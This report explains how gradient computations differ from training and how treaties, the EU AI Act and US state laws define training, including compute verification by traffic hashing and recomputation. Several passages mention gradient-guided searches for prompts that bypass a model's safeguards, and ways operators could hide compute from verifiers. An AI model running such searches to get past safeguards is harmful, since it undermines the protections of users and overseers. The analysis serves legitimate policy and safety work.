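# Gradient computation without training: attribution, adversarial search and input optimization under a legal definition of AI training

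## What a backward pass computes and when it trains a model

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers in those multiplications, and a large language model has billions of them. Training changes the parameters until the outputs improve. Training software decides which way to change each parameter by using a gradient, a list of numbers that measure how much a chosen output would change in response to a small change in each input, intermediate value or weight. Engineers call the gradient computation the backward pass because it runs from the output back towards the input.

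Researchers also run backward passes on models they do not intend to change. Some use them to find which words of a prompt influenced an answer. Others search for prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, or adjust the pixels of an image until some part of a network responds strongly.

This overlap matters because rules about AI training have to define training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual measure of computation). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, devotes much of its analysis to which operations belong in that total. A treaty that limited or paused training would also need a definition. A rule that treated any backward pass as training would cover practically all large-scale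 training and exclude ordinary use of a finished model, but it would also cover gradient-based attribution, adversarial search and input optimization.

### A network with two weights

A small example network has one input x, one intermediate value h (an activation) and one output y. Its two weights, w₁ and w₂, are multipliers, so h = w₁ × x and y = w₂ × h. If x is 2, w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 0.5, running the network in the ordinary way (the forward pass) gives h = 6 and y = 3.

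Suppose the correct output is 5. A loss function expresses the error as a single number. With the squared difference as the loss, the error here is (3 − 5)² = 4. The backward pass then applies the chain rule of calculus, by which the effect of an early quantity on the loss is the product of the effects along the path between them:

- for the output y, 2 × (3 − 5) = −4
- for the weight w₂, −4 × h = −4 × 6 = −24
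- for the activation h, −4 × w₂ = −4 × 0.5 = −2
- for the weight w₁, −2 × x = −2 × 2 = −4
- for the input x, −2 × w₁ = −2 × 3 = −6

A negative gradient means that raising the quantity lowers the loss. For example, with a gradient of −6, raising x from 2 to 2.01 lowers the loss by about 6 × 0.01 = 0.06, from 4 to about 3.94.

The backward pass leaves the network unchanged, and whoever ran it decides how to use the gradients. A developer who wants to train the network subtracts a small fraction of each weight's gradient from that weight. With a fraction of 0.01, w₁ becomes 3.04 and w₂ becomes 0.74, the output rises to about 4.5 and the loss falls to about 0.25. A researcher who wants to explain the output can read x's gradient, −6, without updating anything. Someone looking for a better input keeps the weights fixed and changes x. Subtracting a tenth of x's gradient gives x = 2.6 and a loss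 of 1.21, and further rounds bring x close to 3.33, where the output is the desired 5. The network would still output 3 for an input of 2.

Real networks use vectors and matrices instead of single values and weights, with a simple non-linear function between layers, but the chain rule works in the same way. The alternative is to nudge the weights one at a time and rerun the network after each nudge, which takes P + 1 forward evaluations for P parameters (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025). One forward and one backward pass give the whole gradient with a small multiple of the computation needed for a single forward pass. With 100 billion parameters, this reduces the computation by a factor of tens of billions, which is why large-scale training relies on backward passes.

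### Activation gradients and weight gradients

In the example, the gradients for y, h and x form a chain, each computed from the one before. The gradients for w₂ and w₁ are computed from gradients in that chain, but no later step uses them, so anyone who wants only the gradient for x can skip them.

The same holds at any depth. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) breaks the work at each layer into three steps. One multiplies the arriving gradient by the slope of the layer's non-linear function. The next multiplies the result by the transposed weight matrix to give the activation gradient, which is passed to the preceding layer. The remaining step computes the weight gradient, which is not passed on. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, input a and output gradient g, the activation gradient is Wᵀg, so it depends on the layer's weights. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues,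 2026) writes the weight gradient as gaᵀ, which depends on the input activation stored during the forward pass.

Software libraries traditionally compute both products in one backward function. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024) separated them in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* to reduce the time chips spend idle. Developers often spread the layers of a large model over many chips, and each chip must wait for an activation gradient from the chip that holds the following layers. No other chip needs the weight gradients in the meantime, so each chip can compute its own while it waits. Scheduling the two products separately raised training throughput by up to 23% over a standard schedule with similar memory, and by up to 31% with more memory.

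Large training runs now use this split between input gradients and weight gradients. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) schedules "backward for input" and "backward for weights" as separate blocks, and *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another large language model, describes delaying some of the weight-gradient work to keep chips busy. *A Tabular Schedule Abstraction for Communication-Aware Evaluation of Pipeline-Parallel LLM Training* (Barley, Leis and colleagues, 2026) simulates such schedules, with separate phases for activation gradients and weight gradients.

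The two products also run as different programs on the chip. In *How does requires_grad work?*, a forum discussion about the software library PyTorch, a contributor profiled a network of three convolutional layers. With all three trainable, the chip ran two activation-gradient programs and three weight-gradient programs. When the contributor froze the middle layer (held its parameters fixed), the chip ran one fewer weight-gradient program but still ran both activation-gradient programs. Another thread, *Backpropagation with requires_grad=False*, explains that a user can freeze every parameter and still get a valid gradient for the input by requesting only that gradient, while the parameters receive none.

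Researchers have to choose to freeze a model, though. According to PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), .backward(), the command that starts the backward pass, computes and stores a gradient for every model parameter by default. A researcher who wants only the gradient for an image but does not freeze the model will also compute all the weight gradients, without using them. Stored weight gradients may therefore result from untidy code rather than training.

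### What each product costs

In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Each of the two backward products is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the forward one. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives a total of 6N FLOP per token for training, made up of 2N for the forward pass, 2N for the activation gradients and 2N for the weight gradients. This rule is a usable approximation. For Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count.

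Work on a frozen model needs only the forward pass and the activation gradients, or about 4N operations. The annex to Erben and colleagues' study makes the same adjustment, lowering the multiplier from six to four when parameters are frozen. Analysis with a backward pass therefore takes about two-thirds as much compute as a training pass over the same text.

That gap shrinks as texts get longer. The rule of thumb leaves out the core of attention, the operation by which a language model relates tokens to one another. This step has no weights, so it adds compute to the forward pass and the activation gradients but not to the weight gradients. Qi and colleagues give formulas that include it. For a model with a width (the length of the vector that represents each token) of 4,096 and sequences of 1,024 tokens, activation gradients take 4% more compute than the forward pass, weight gradients take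 4% less, and frozen-weight analysis takes 68% of the compute of a training pass. When the sequence is eight times as long as the model is wide, the same formulas give 86%. According to How To Scale Your Model, attention should start to dominate training compute at roughly that ratio.

Memory limits can close the gap. A backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, and How To Scale Your Model estimates that keeping all of them would take 84 terabytes for a 64-layer model with 4 million tokens in a batch. Developers often discard most of the activations and recompute them when the backward pass needs them, which adds up to one extra forward pass. With full recomputation, frozen-weight analysis takes about 6N, as much as training without recomputation.

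An input search also needs the gradient with respect to the input, which ordinary training can do without. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio*, which counts the operations for small networks, finds that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass in every layer except the first, where the two take the same number. The first layer has no earlier layer to pass a gradient to, and training an image classifier doesn't require the gradient with respect to the photograph. Optimizing the photograph does require it, but in a deep network computing it accounts for a small part of the total operations.

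### Where each kind of work stops

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on large clusters, divides a training step into three stages:

1. The forward pass produces the outputs.
2. The backward pass computes the gradients.
3. The optimizer update uses the weight gradients to change the parameters.

In PyTorch the second and third stages are separate commands, .backward() and .step(), and the parameters don't change until the program calls .step(). Some texts combine these stages. PyTorch's own tutorial introduces backpropagation as the stage in which a network "adjusts its parameters", and the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) includes the update in the backward pass, as Epoch AI does in its tally. A statute that borrowed its definition from one of these sources would cover the update, which is the only step that changes the model, while a statute that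 used Hugging Face's definition would leave it out.

The parameter update accounts for very little of the arithmetic in training. Epoch AI puts it at 2 FLOP per parameter per batch for plain gradient descent and about 18 for Adam, a more elaborate optimizer. Recent language models use batches of 4 to 60 million tokens, according to Hugging Face. For a model with N parameters, the forward and backward passes on a batch of 4 million tokens take 24 million × N FLOP, while an Adam update takes about 18 × N, so the updates make up less than a millionth of the computation in a training run. Developers also commonly split a batch into pieces, run a backward pass on each and add up the gradients before making a single update, so a backward pass can belong to a training run even when no update immediately follows it.

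The table shows how far each kind of work goes toward training a model. One forward pass takes 2N FLOP per token for a language model with N parameters. The compute figures exclude attention and recomputation.

| Work | Activation gradients | Weight gradients | Optimizer update | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | No | No | No | 1 |
| Attribution to inputs or internal components | Yes | No | No | About 2 |
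| Gradient-guided prompt search | Yes | No | No (the prompt changes) | About 2 |
| Image optimization | Yes | No | No (the image changes) | About 2 |
| Training-data attribution | Yes | Yes | Usually none | About 3, plus comparisons |
| Adapter training | Yes, through frozen layers | Only for the new parameters | Only for the new parameters | Slightly over 2 |
| Full training | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 3 |

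Training-data attribution makes it harder to define training by weight gradients. It estimates how much individual training examples contributed to an output, and many of its methods do this by comparing weight gradients. In the two-weight network, the example with input 2 and correct output 5 gave gradients of −4 for w₁ and −24 for w₂. Another example, with input 1 and correct output 2, gives −0.5 and −3. Multiplying the matching gradients and adding the results gives 2 + 72 = 74. The positive score means that a small training step on either example would also reduce the error on the other, but computing the score changes no weights. Liu and colleagues built software that does this kind of attribution for language models of up to 110 billion parameters on four chips, collecting the gradients from ordinary `.backward()` calls.

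Their software can also avoid forming the weight gradients. Since a weight gradient is the product of an activation and an output gradient, the software can compare gradients using those factors directly. For w₂ in the example, 6 × 3 × (−4) × (−1) gives the same 72. This method is exact, and it takes less computation for short texts and wide layers. A rule that depended on whether someone computed weight gradients would therefore treat two mathematically identical analyses differently. The software can also attach to a live training run, where one backward pass serves both the attribution and the update.

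Some analysis does change parameters. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) presents a method that takes a sentence the model generated and makes two altered copies of the model, one by gradient descent on that sentence and one by gradient ascent. It then computes the loss of each training example under both copies and ranks the examples by how much the loss changes. The copies are used only to explain the original model, whose parameters stay the same.

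Adapter training raises the opposite difficulty, because it is real training but takes little more compute than analysis. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones alongside them. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the leading method, each weight matrix W becomes W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are matrices that together have far fewer parameters than W. The backward pass still carries activation gradients through the frozen layers, but it computes weight gradients only for B and A. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates the compute required for an n-by-n matrix. Full fine-tuning takes 3n² multiply-adds per token, while LoRA takes 2n² + 6nr, where r is the narrow dimension of B and A. With n at 4,096 and r at 16, LoRA takes 67.4% of the compute of full fine-tuning, and a frozen-weight analysis performs the same arithmetic for all but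 about one percentage point of that.

Whether a job computes gradients, or even weight gradients, therefore does not determine whether it trains a model. A job can fine-tune a model without computing gradients for any of its original weights, and computing gradients for all of those weights need not change the model.

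## The case for counting every backward pass as training

Under a gradient-occurrence test, any job that runs a backward pass counts as training, whatever the operator does with the gradients. No enacted law or published draft treaty appears to adopt such a test, but there is a serious case for one, based mainly on enforcement. Regulators increasingly use cumulative training compute to decide which models need oversight. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that regulators depend on developers to report that figure, because nobody has a technical means of verifying training. Rival states would be unlikely to trust each other's figures, so a treaty between them would need a test that inspectors could apply themselves.

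### One fact to establish

An inspector applying a gradient-occurrence test only has to establish whether a job ran a backward pass. Checking for parameter changes would be less reliable, because the update is a tiny part of the computation and may come only after several backward passes. An operator could also send the gradients to another site and update a copy of the model there, leaving the parameters in the inspected building unchanged. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns of a related trick, in which an operator hides forbidden model weights in output that looks harmless. The inspector doesn't need to trace any of this under a gradient-occurrence test, because the violation is complete once the backward pass runs.

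The timing would matter most for automatic enforcement. Baker and colleagues describe one option, a chip that blocks forbidden workloads. The chip couldn't determine how a researcher will later use a gradient, but its system software could in principle detect a backward pass and stop it. Baker and colleagues consider current AI chips too insecure for this, and millions of them might have to be replaced.

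A rule without exemptions also makes violations harder to excuse. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, is the most detailed public design for checking how rival states use their chips. It assumes an operator who will cheat only if the cheating can stay hidden. Inspections deter such an operator when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. The deterrent weakens if the operator can dismiss an anomaly as a technical fault. An exemption for research would also let the operator claim that the gradients were for interpretability. Cankaya notes that software can settle whether a model is on an approved list, while deciding whether its outputs reveal a forbidden use takes judgement. Counting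 every backward pass as training likewise requires inspectors to establish only the fact that one occurred, without settling disputes about its purpose.

The economic cost of banning backward passes looks small because a finished language model needs only forward passes to answer questions, write code or run as an agent. Google was processing about 480 trillion text tokens a month around the end of 2025, according to Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, and a ban would not affect that business. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities built for inference, to protect models from theft, and concludes that engineers could build them today with proven technology. Companies that fine-tune models for customers would lose business, but a treaty that restricted training would probably be intended to restrict some of that work anyway.

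The test would still miss some ways of improving a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust its weights to favour the successful attempts. Most of the work is generating and scoring the attempts, which requires only forward passes. Clymer also suggests that evolutionary methods, which try variations without computing gradients, might replace the remaining backward passes.

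### How an inference-only regime would have the same effect

A government could end up with a gradient-occurrence test without writing one into law. If an agreement allows only declared inference on monitored chips, it excludes every backward pass, including those that don't change the model's weights.

A draft treaty by MIRI researchers, which aims to prevent the development of superintelligence until it is safe, lends some support to counting every backward pass as training. Its Article VII would let inspectors restrict how chips operate, so as to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. The article does not mention backward passes, and gradient analysis of a frozen model fits neither category well, because it isn't ordinary inference and doesn't train anything. Inspectors who approved only what they could confirm as inference would exclude it.

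*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers cruder ways to allow inference while blocking large training runs, such as chips that can only do inference and limits on the connections between chips. It also warns that a state that controls its own data centres might blur the distinction between inference and training. Recomputation addresses that problem by making the operator account for individual pieces of work.

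In Cankaya's design, devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. They reduce it to hashes, short strings of digits that act as fingerprints. Changing any part of the traffic changes its hash, but nobody can read the traffic from the hash. For a chatbot request, the capture stage works as follows:

1. The prompt enters the monitored servers and the response leaves over the same connection.
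2. The tap hashes all the traffic in small groups of packets, without interpreting it.
3. The operator and the verifier both receive the hashes.
4. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap is not leaking secrets.
5. The operator keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest, a record of what it claims each stretch of traffic was.

*If you can't trust then verify* describes a similar arrangement, in which the operator relays each hash to the verifier and so can see everything that leaves the building. The traffic itself, which may include customers' conversations, stays on site.

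The checking happens later, on a random sample:

1. The verifier chooses some of the stored hashes.
2. The operator supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the computation. These include the exact weights, the type of chip, the software versions and the batch size (how many requests the chips processed together).
3. Computers trusted by each side, in a sealed room at the operator's site, confirm that the traffic matches the hashes and the manifest.
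4. The same computers run the declared computation again and compare the result with the recorded output.
5. Software screens the reconstructed job for compliance, including whether it was inference or training and whether the model was on the approved list.
6. The computers compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. If there is no problem, the verifier may learn nothing beyond which hashes passed.

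An operator who cannot produce the traffic behind a hash fails immediately. If the recomputed output differs from the record, the two sides investigate, since the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

Exact comparison is difficult because computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If the verifier tolerates small mismatches, the operator can hide data in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier can reproduce inference outputs to the last bit if the operator reports how the computation ran, so each check is a simple pass or fail. An earlier method that used specially written chip programs cut throughput by about 20%.

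The verifier can detect widespread false records with few checks. If a fraction p of the records is false, and every check of a false record exposes it, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% of records are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of detection, and if 0.1% are false, 3,000 checks give the same chance. For a given p, the required number of checks does not grow with the size of the data centre. But if only one record in 100,000 came from an undeclared backward pass, 3,000 checks would find one only about 3% of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a large hidden training run than at exposing an occasional experiment.

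Suppose a lab uses the monitored servers to score how much each word in a prompt influenced an answer. If the manifest describes the job as ordinary inference, the recomputation produces text instead of scores and the check fails. If the lab declares the job accurately, the auditing computers can reproduce the scores, because Cankaya's design allows for replaying training steps as well as forward passes. The job then goes to the compliance screen, and if the permitted list includes only inference, the job is a violation even though the lab declared it openly.

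Which workloads go on the permitted list is a political choice, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a device for capturing and hashing a data centre's traffic, explicitly leaves it aside. Negotiators could still choose an inference-only list because of cost. Cankaya explains that taps for inference can surround a unit of a few hundred chips, because the traffic that matters is mostly text. Large training runs spread over many such units, so monitoring them requires either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on much faster internal connections. Analysis of a frozen model that fits within one unit requires neither, so the extra cost of monitoring training is a weak reason to exclude such analysis from the list.

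Baker and colleagues outline a more intrusive scheme, in which taps would record random samples of the data passing between servers, or possibly between individual chips. The samples would include kernels, the small programs that chips execute. The verifier would re-run some kernels on secured chips to confirm that they do what the operator claims, then use the records to check that the cluster ran only the declared code. This last step is an unsolved problem. If researchers solved it, the records would work well for a gradient-occurrence test, because chips compute activation gradients and weight gradients with dedicated kernels.

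The scheme also covers declared training. The verifier checks inference by re-running a random sample of prompts, and checks training by repeating the part of the run between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips for multiple months, to avoid intruding on smaller projects. The training-data attribution that Liu and colleagues ran on four chips would be far below that size. A gradient-occurrence test with a similar minimum would cover much less research than one that applied to every machine.

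### How strict the regime might have to be

Clymer asks what it would take for inference verification to slow training substantially. The main worry is a developer who keeps about 5% of its chips in secret data centres. The developer could use its declared chips to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, smuggle out the best ones and compute the weight updates in secret. Clymer expects that any one of three measures would make this impractical with current algorithms:

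- **Accounting for more than 95% of computation.** The verifier estimates how much work the declared inference required and compares it with the capacity of the servers. Once less than 5% is unexplained, the declared chips add little to what the secret ones can already do.
- **Wiping memory every few minutes.** The developer has to keep sending updated models to the declared servers. At a permitted rate of 100 kilobytes per second, a 3-gigabyte model takes about 8 hours to arrive, so each wipe would erase it long before it was complete.
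- **Reducing covert output below 0.01%.** Prototypes left room to hide data in about 1% of a server's output. A developer might manage with the best 1% of attempts, but keeping only one in 10,000 goes far beyond any published method.

No one had demonstrated a system that met these thresholds when Clymer wrote the post. According to a later, more optimistic edit, such a system could feasibly be developed at short notice, and recomputation and checks on memory use in particular would probably work. Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that get around such measures, unless AI greatly accelerated the research.

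A regime this strict would allow little unexplained work on declared machines. But in Clymer's scenario the declared machines run no backward passes, which weakens the argument for a ban. They run forward passes for an undeclared model, so a test that checks only whether gradients were computed would not flag them. The thresholds call for the operator to account for nearly all its computation or output, and it can account for a backward pass by declaring it and letting the verifier reproduce it.

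*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test that does not depend on backward passes. It argues that inference naturally divides into separate compartments and that frontier training cannot. To reproduce one answer from a chatbot, a verifier needs the fixed model, at most a few megabytes of text and a modest amount of computation. Reproducing one training step requires the latest weights and the optimizer's stored values, which come to roughly 10 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Attribution on a frozen model is closer to inference. It starts from the fixed model and a single prompt and needs only modest computation, so it could plausibly pass a test that a large training run would fail.

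### Clear rules that catch the wrong work

The possibility of such a test strengthens the main objection to the gradient-occurrence rule, which is that a clear rule can still cover the wrong activities. Two inspectors would usually agree on whether a job had run a backward pass, but their finding might have little to do with the danger the treaty was meant to address. A researcher who uses gradients to investigate why a model gives deceptive answers has not made a more capable model. Baker and colleagues make the general point that states can verify compliance with a technical rule and still need a separate analysis of whether the rule serves its purpose.

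Defenders of the test can reply that a regulator could license the work caught by the rule, or move it to separate machines under supervision, instead of stopping it. Existing proposals contain most of the necessary parts, although none appears to set out a licensing scheme for interpretability research. *Introducing Plan A* describes an agreement in which two countries move their AI chips to licensed data centres and let each other's auditors inspect the sites. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", where the verifier supplies and runs the chips while the other side controls what information leaves. They intend these clusters for checking declarations, but researchers could in principle use something similar for gradient analysis.

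Licensing would sacrifice some of the rule's appeal, because officials would have to judge whether an applicant's purpose was genuine. Arguments over exemptions would move from the treaty to the licensing office. But the burden would shift to developers, who would need permission in advance. An unlicensed backward pass would remain a violation however the developer explained it afterwards.

Separate machines preserve more of the rule's simplicity, because any backward pass in an ordinary data centre would still be a violation. But researchers would have to load valuable model weights onto hardware that a rival state might partly control. Cankaya's design allows practically no information to leak from the auditing room to the verifier, since even a few bits could matter. The room might hold only three server racks, enough to spot-check a sample of jobs but possibly far too little for a whole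 field's research.

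## The case for counting only changes to a model's parameters

Under a parameter-update test, computation counts as training only if it changes a model's parameters or contributes to changing them. Analysis of a finished model does not count, however many backward passes it takes. The main argument for the test is that rules about AI training are meant to cover people who make models more capable, and ordinary training does this by changing weights. Published definitions of training mostly take this approach, but they differ on which models matter and how much of the work leading up to an update counts.

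### Two draft agreements

The draft treaty by MIRI researchers appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article II of the treaty defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search and learning methods. Its examples include pre-training (the main training on large datasets), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play.

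This definition doesn't depend on gradients. An evolutionary method that altered weights at random and kept the improvements would count as training, although it would not count under a test based on whether gradients were computed. The list of examples also includes large searches over hyperparameters (the settings developers choose before training), but only searches that "update parameters".

The same article's definition of the methods used to create frontier models covers architectures, optimizers, data generation and training algorithms, but excludes methods that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". Ordinary prompting needs only forward passes, so the example doesn't show whether the drafters had gradient-based analysis in mind. The exclusion's general wording still applies to such analysis, because attribution on a frozen model changes no parameters.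 A soft prompt, a sequence of learned vectors that stands in for words, is a harder case.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, uses the same definition of a training run. Both it and *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs (those that follow a model's pre-training) above 10²³ FLOP. Developers must report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance and may carry out smaller ones without oversight.

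The two drafts differ more in what happens after a developer reports a run. Under the treaty, silence from the inspection agency for 30 days counts as approval, unless the agency asks for more time. Under the agreement, inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing at the site, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. A wrong classification would therefore burden a research group much more under the agreement.

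Work that falls outside the definition of training can still break other rules. Scher and colleagues separately restrict research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI. An interpretability study that led to such a reduction could fall under that restriction even if it changed no weights.

### Counting toward a deployed model

For a single model's total under the EU AI Act, Erben and colleagues propose a basic rule that includes all computation "directly contributing to parameter updates in the final deployed model". For doubtful techniques they ask two questions, and a yes to either one brings the computation into the total:

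1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state?

The second question is included because the update and its backward pass can be a small part of the computation a model learns from. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, chose each move by searching possible future positions, then trained on the results. Each search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on the resulting move took about 10¹¹, so counting only the training step would have missed over 99% of the computation. The search results also depended on how well the program played at the time and would have lost much of their value for training a different model, so Erben and colleagues count the searches.

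The researchers count adversarial example generation for the same reason. Their example is generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Each network's output trains the other, so neither network's work can be separated from training. The researchers would count both the training and the inference compute.

Searching for prompts that break a frozen model's safeguards is different from adversarial training. Read literally, the second question could cover this search, because the prompt is an input that is specific to the model and depends on its current weights. The surrounding text supports a narrower reading, under which the search counts only if someone trains on its results. The table of examples describes this category as computation that creates inputs "for gradient updates", and the annex excludes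 outputs that never feed into gradient computations affecting the deployed model. A statute that copied the question without those qualifications could cover a great deal of safety testing.

The rule therefore leaves out many backward passes and includes some forward passes. Erben and colleagues work through direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, using the published recipe for Tülu 405B. They exclude generating and rating the answers, because other developers could reuse the results. They include the forward passes in which a frozen reference copy of the model assigns probabilities to the answers, because those probabilities are useful only for training this model. These passes and the training itself total about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly five orders of magnitude less than the original training.

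The two definitions also treat failed experiments differently. Article II covers the training of any AI, while Erben and colleagues count only work that reaches the deployed model, which excludes abandoned branches. One attribution method makes two altered copies of a model to explain the original. Making those copies would be a training run under the treaty, although far too small to report, and would add nothing to the original's total in the EU study. Both choices make sense, because a treaty against dangerous training has to cover models that nobody releases, while a measure of one model's capabilities does not.

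Some analysis could still enter the EU total because of how compute is measured. Erben and colleagues propose taking the geometric mean of two estimates, one based on the model's size and training data and the other on the number of chips, their speed, utilization and hours of use. The chip-based estimate includes everything that ran on the hardware. If analysis on the training cluster raised that estimate by 10% and the developer hadn't logged it separately, the mean would rise by about 5%.

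### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide to SB 53 by the law firm Orrick. New York lawmakers adopted nearly the same wording when they amended their law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also dropped a provision that covered models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, in this case a frontier model. Illinois's governor signed a similar bill, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises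 the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Neither the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* nor the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes "training" in its list of definitions. The closest either comes is to define a model weight as a numerical parameter "adjusted through training". That implies that training adjusts weights, but it doesn't rule out counting work that leaves them unchanged as training.

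The phrase "material modifications" supports this reading more strongly. Both statutes describe these as modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and someone who only computes a gradient hasn't modified anything. But the phrase is not restricted to weights, and California lawmakers have considered much broader language. An early version of SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, defined post-training modification as changing a model's capabilities "by any means", according to a California State Assembly summary. An optimized prompt that made a model better at a task might have qualified. The final bill still had a category for copies with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

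Pistillo and Villalobos also found that the 2023 federal Executive Order 14110 left unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold. The state laws settled this by naming fine-tuning. Lawmakers could settle the status of gradient analysis just as easily, for example by limiting material modifications to changes in model weights.

### Four jobs under the same wording

A saliency map shows which pixels or words most affected an output, and is often computed from the gradient with respect to the input. This is the easiest case because nobody optimizes any parameters, so there is no training run under Article II. The answer to both of Erben and colleagues' questions is no, provided nobody trains on the map. The developer also has not modified the model in the sense of the state laws. The result is the same even if the code needlessly stores every weight gradient.

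A gradient that is computed and then discarded is almost as easy to classify, because on its own it optimizes nothing. The case is harder when a developer discards the gradients from a faulty batch in the middle of a training run. Article II applies to the whole process, so the wasted computation arguably counts. The EU rule seems to exclude it because it never contributed to an update, though the difference matters only when the total is near a threshold.

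Stored gradients are harder to classify. Suppose a lab saves the weight gradients for a million training examples. Comparing them to find which examples influenced an answer isn't training, but if the lab uses them to change the weights a month later, the original backward passes contributed to an update. The EU study's annex excludes outputs that never affect the deployed model through later gradient computations. An inspector can't verify this during a visit, because the lab could still use the gradients afterward. The draft agreements also require developers to report a large run before it starts, so a lab that decided to update the weights only after storing the gradients would already have done most of the work without a report.

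The lab could gain only so much this way. If it computed all million gradients at the same weights, they would amount to one very large batch, enough for one update or perhaps a few, whereas a normal training run computes fresh gradients after every update. A drafter could cover the remaining risk by treating stored weight gradients as part of a training run until the operator deletes them. The rule would also have to cover stored activations and output gradients, because an operator could compute the weight gradients from the two together.

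The last case is a search whose results later become training data. A lab might find 10,000 prompts that defeat its model's safeguards, then fine-tune the model to refuse them. The fine-tuning is training under all of these texts, but whether the search also counts depends on how closely the two are connected. Article II lists iterative self-play as training, so a program that alternates between searching for prompts and updating the model probably counts as one process. A search that another team ran months earlier looks more like data collection.

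Whether the search counts toward the EU total depends on whether other developers could reuse the prompts. If the prompts also work on other models, they resemble synthetic data (data that an AI generated), which Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out. The search does count if the prompts are model-specific because they exploit quirks of the current model. The lab might not know which is true until it tries the prompts on other models. The researchers acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model's capabilities, which points toward counting the search in either case. The New York and Illinois statutes include computing "for" fine-tuning but don't specify which earlier steps that covers.

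### How much work a size threshold does

Most research would be too small for these ambiguities to matter. Attribution with frozen weights takes about 4 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 2.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for a model with 70 billion parameters. Even if the draft agreements counted every backward pass, a lab could process about 36 billion tokens with that model before it reached the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. A study of 100,000 prompts with 1,000 tokens each would use less than 0.3% of that compute.

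The table shows how many tokens a lab could analyse before reaching each threshold if attribution counted as training. The figures leave out attention and recomputation. Full recomputation would reduce them by a third.

| Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Reporting and monitoring in both drafts | 36 billion | 6.2 billion | 2.5 billion |
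| 10²³ | Ban on post-training in both drafts | 357 billion | 62 billion | 25 billion |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on any training run in both drafts | 3.6 trillion | 617 billion | 250 billion |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of high-impact capabilities | 36 trillion | 6.2 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | Frontier model under the three state laws | 357 trillion | 62 trillion | 25 trillion |

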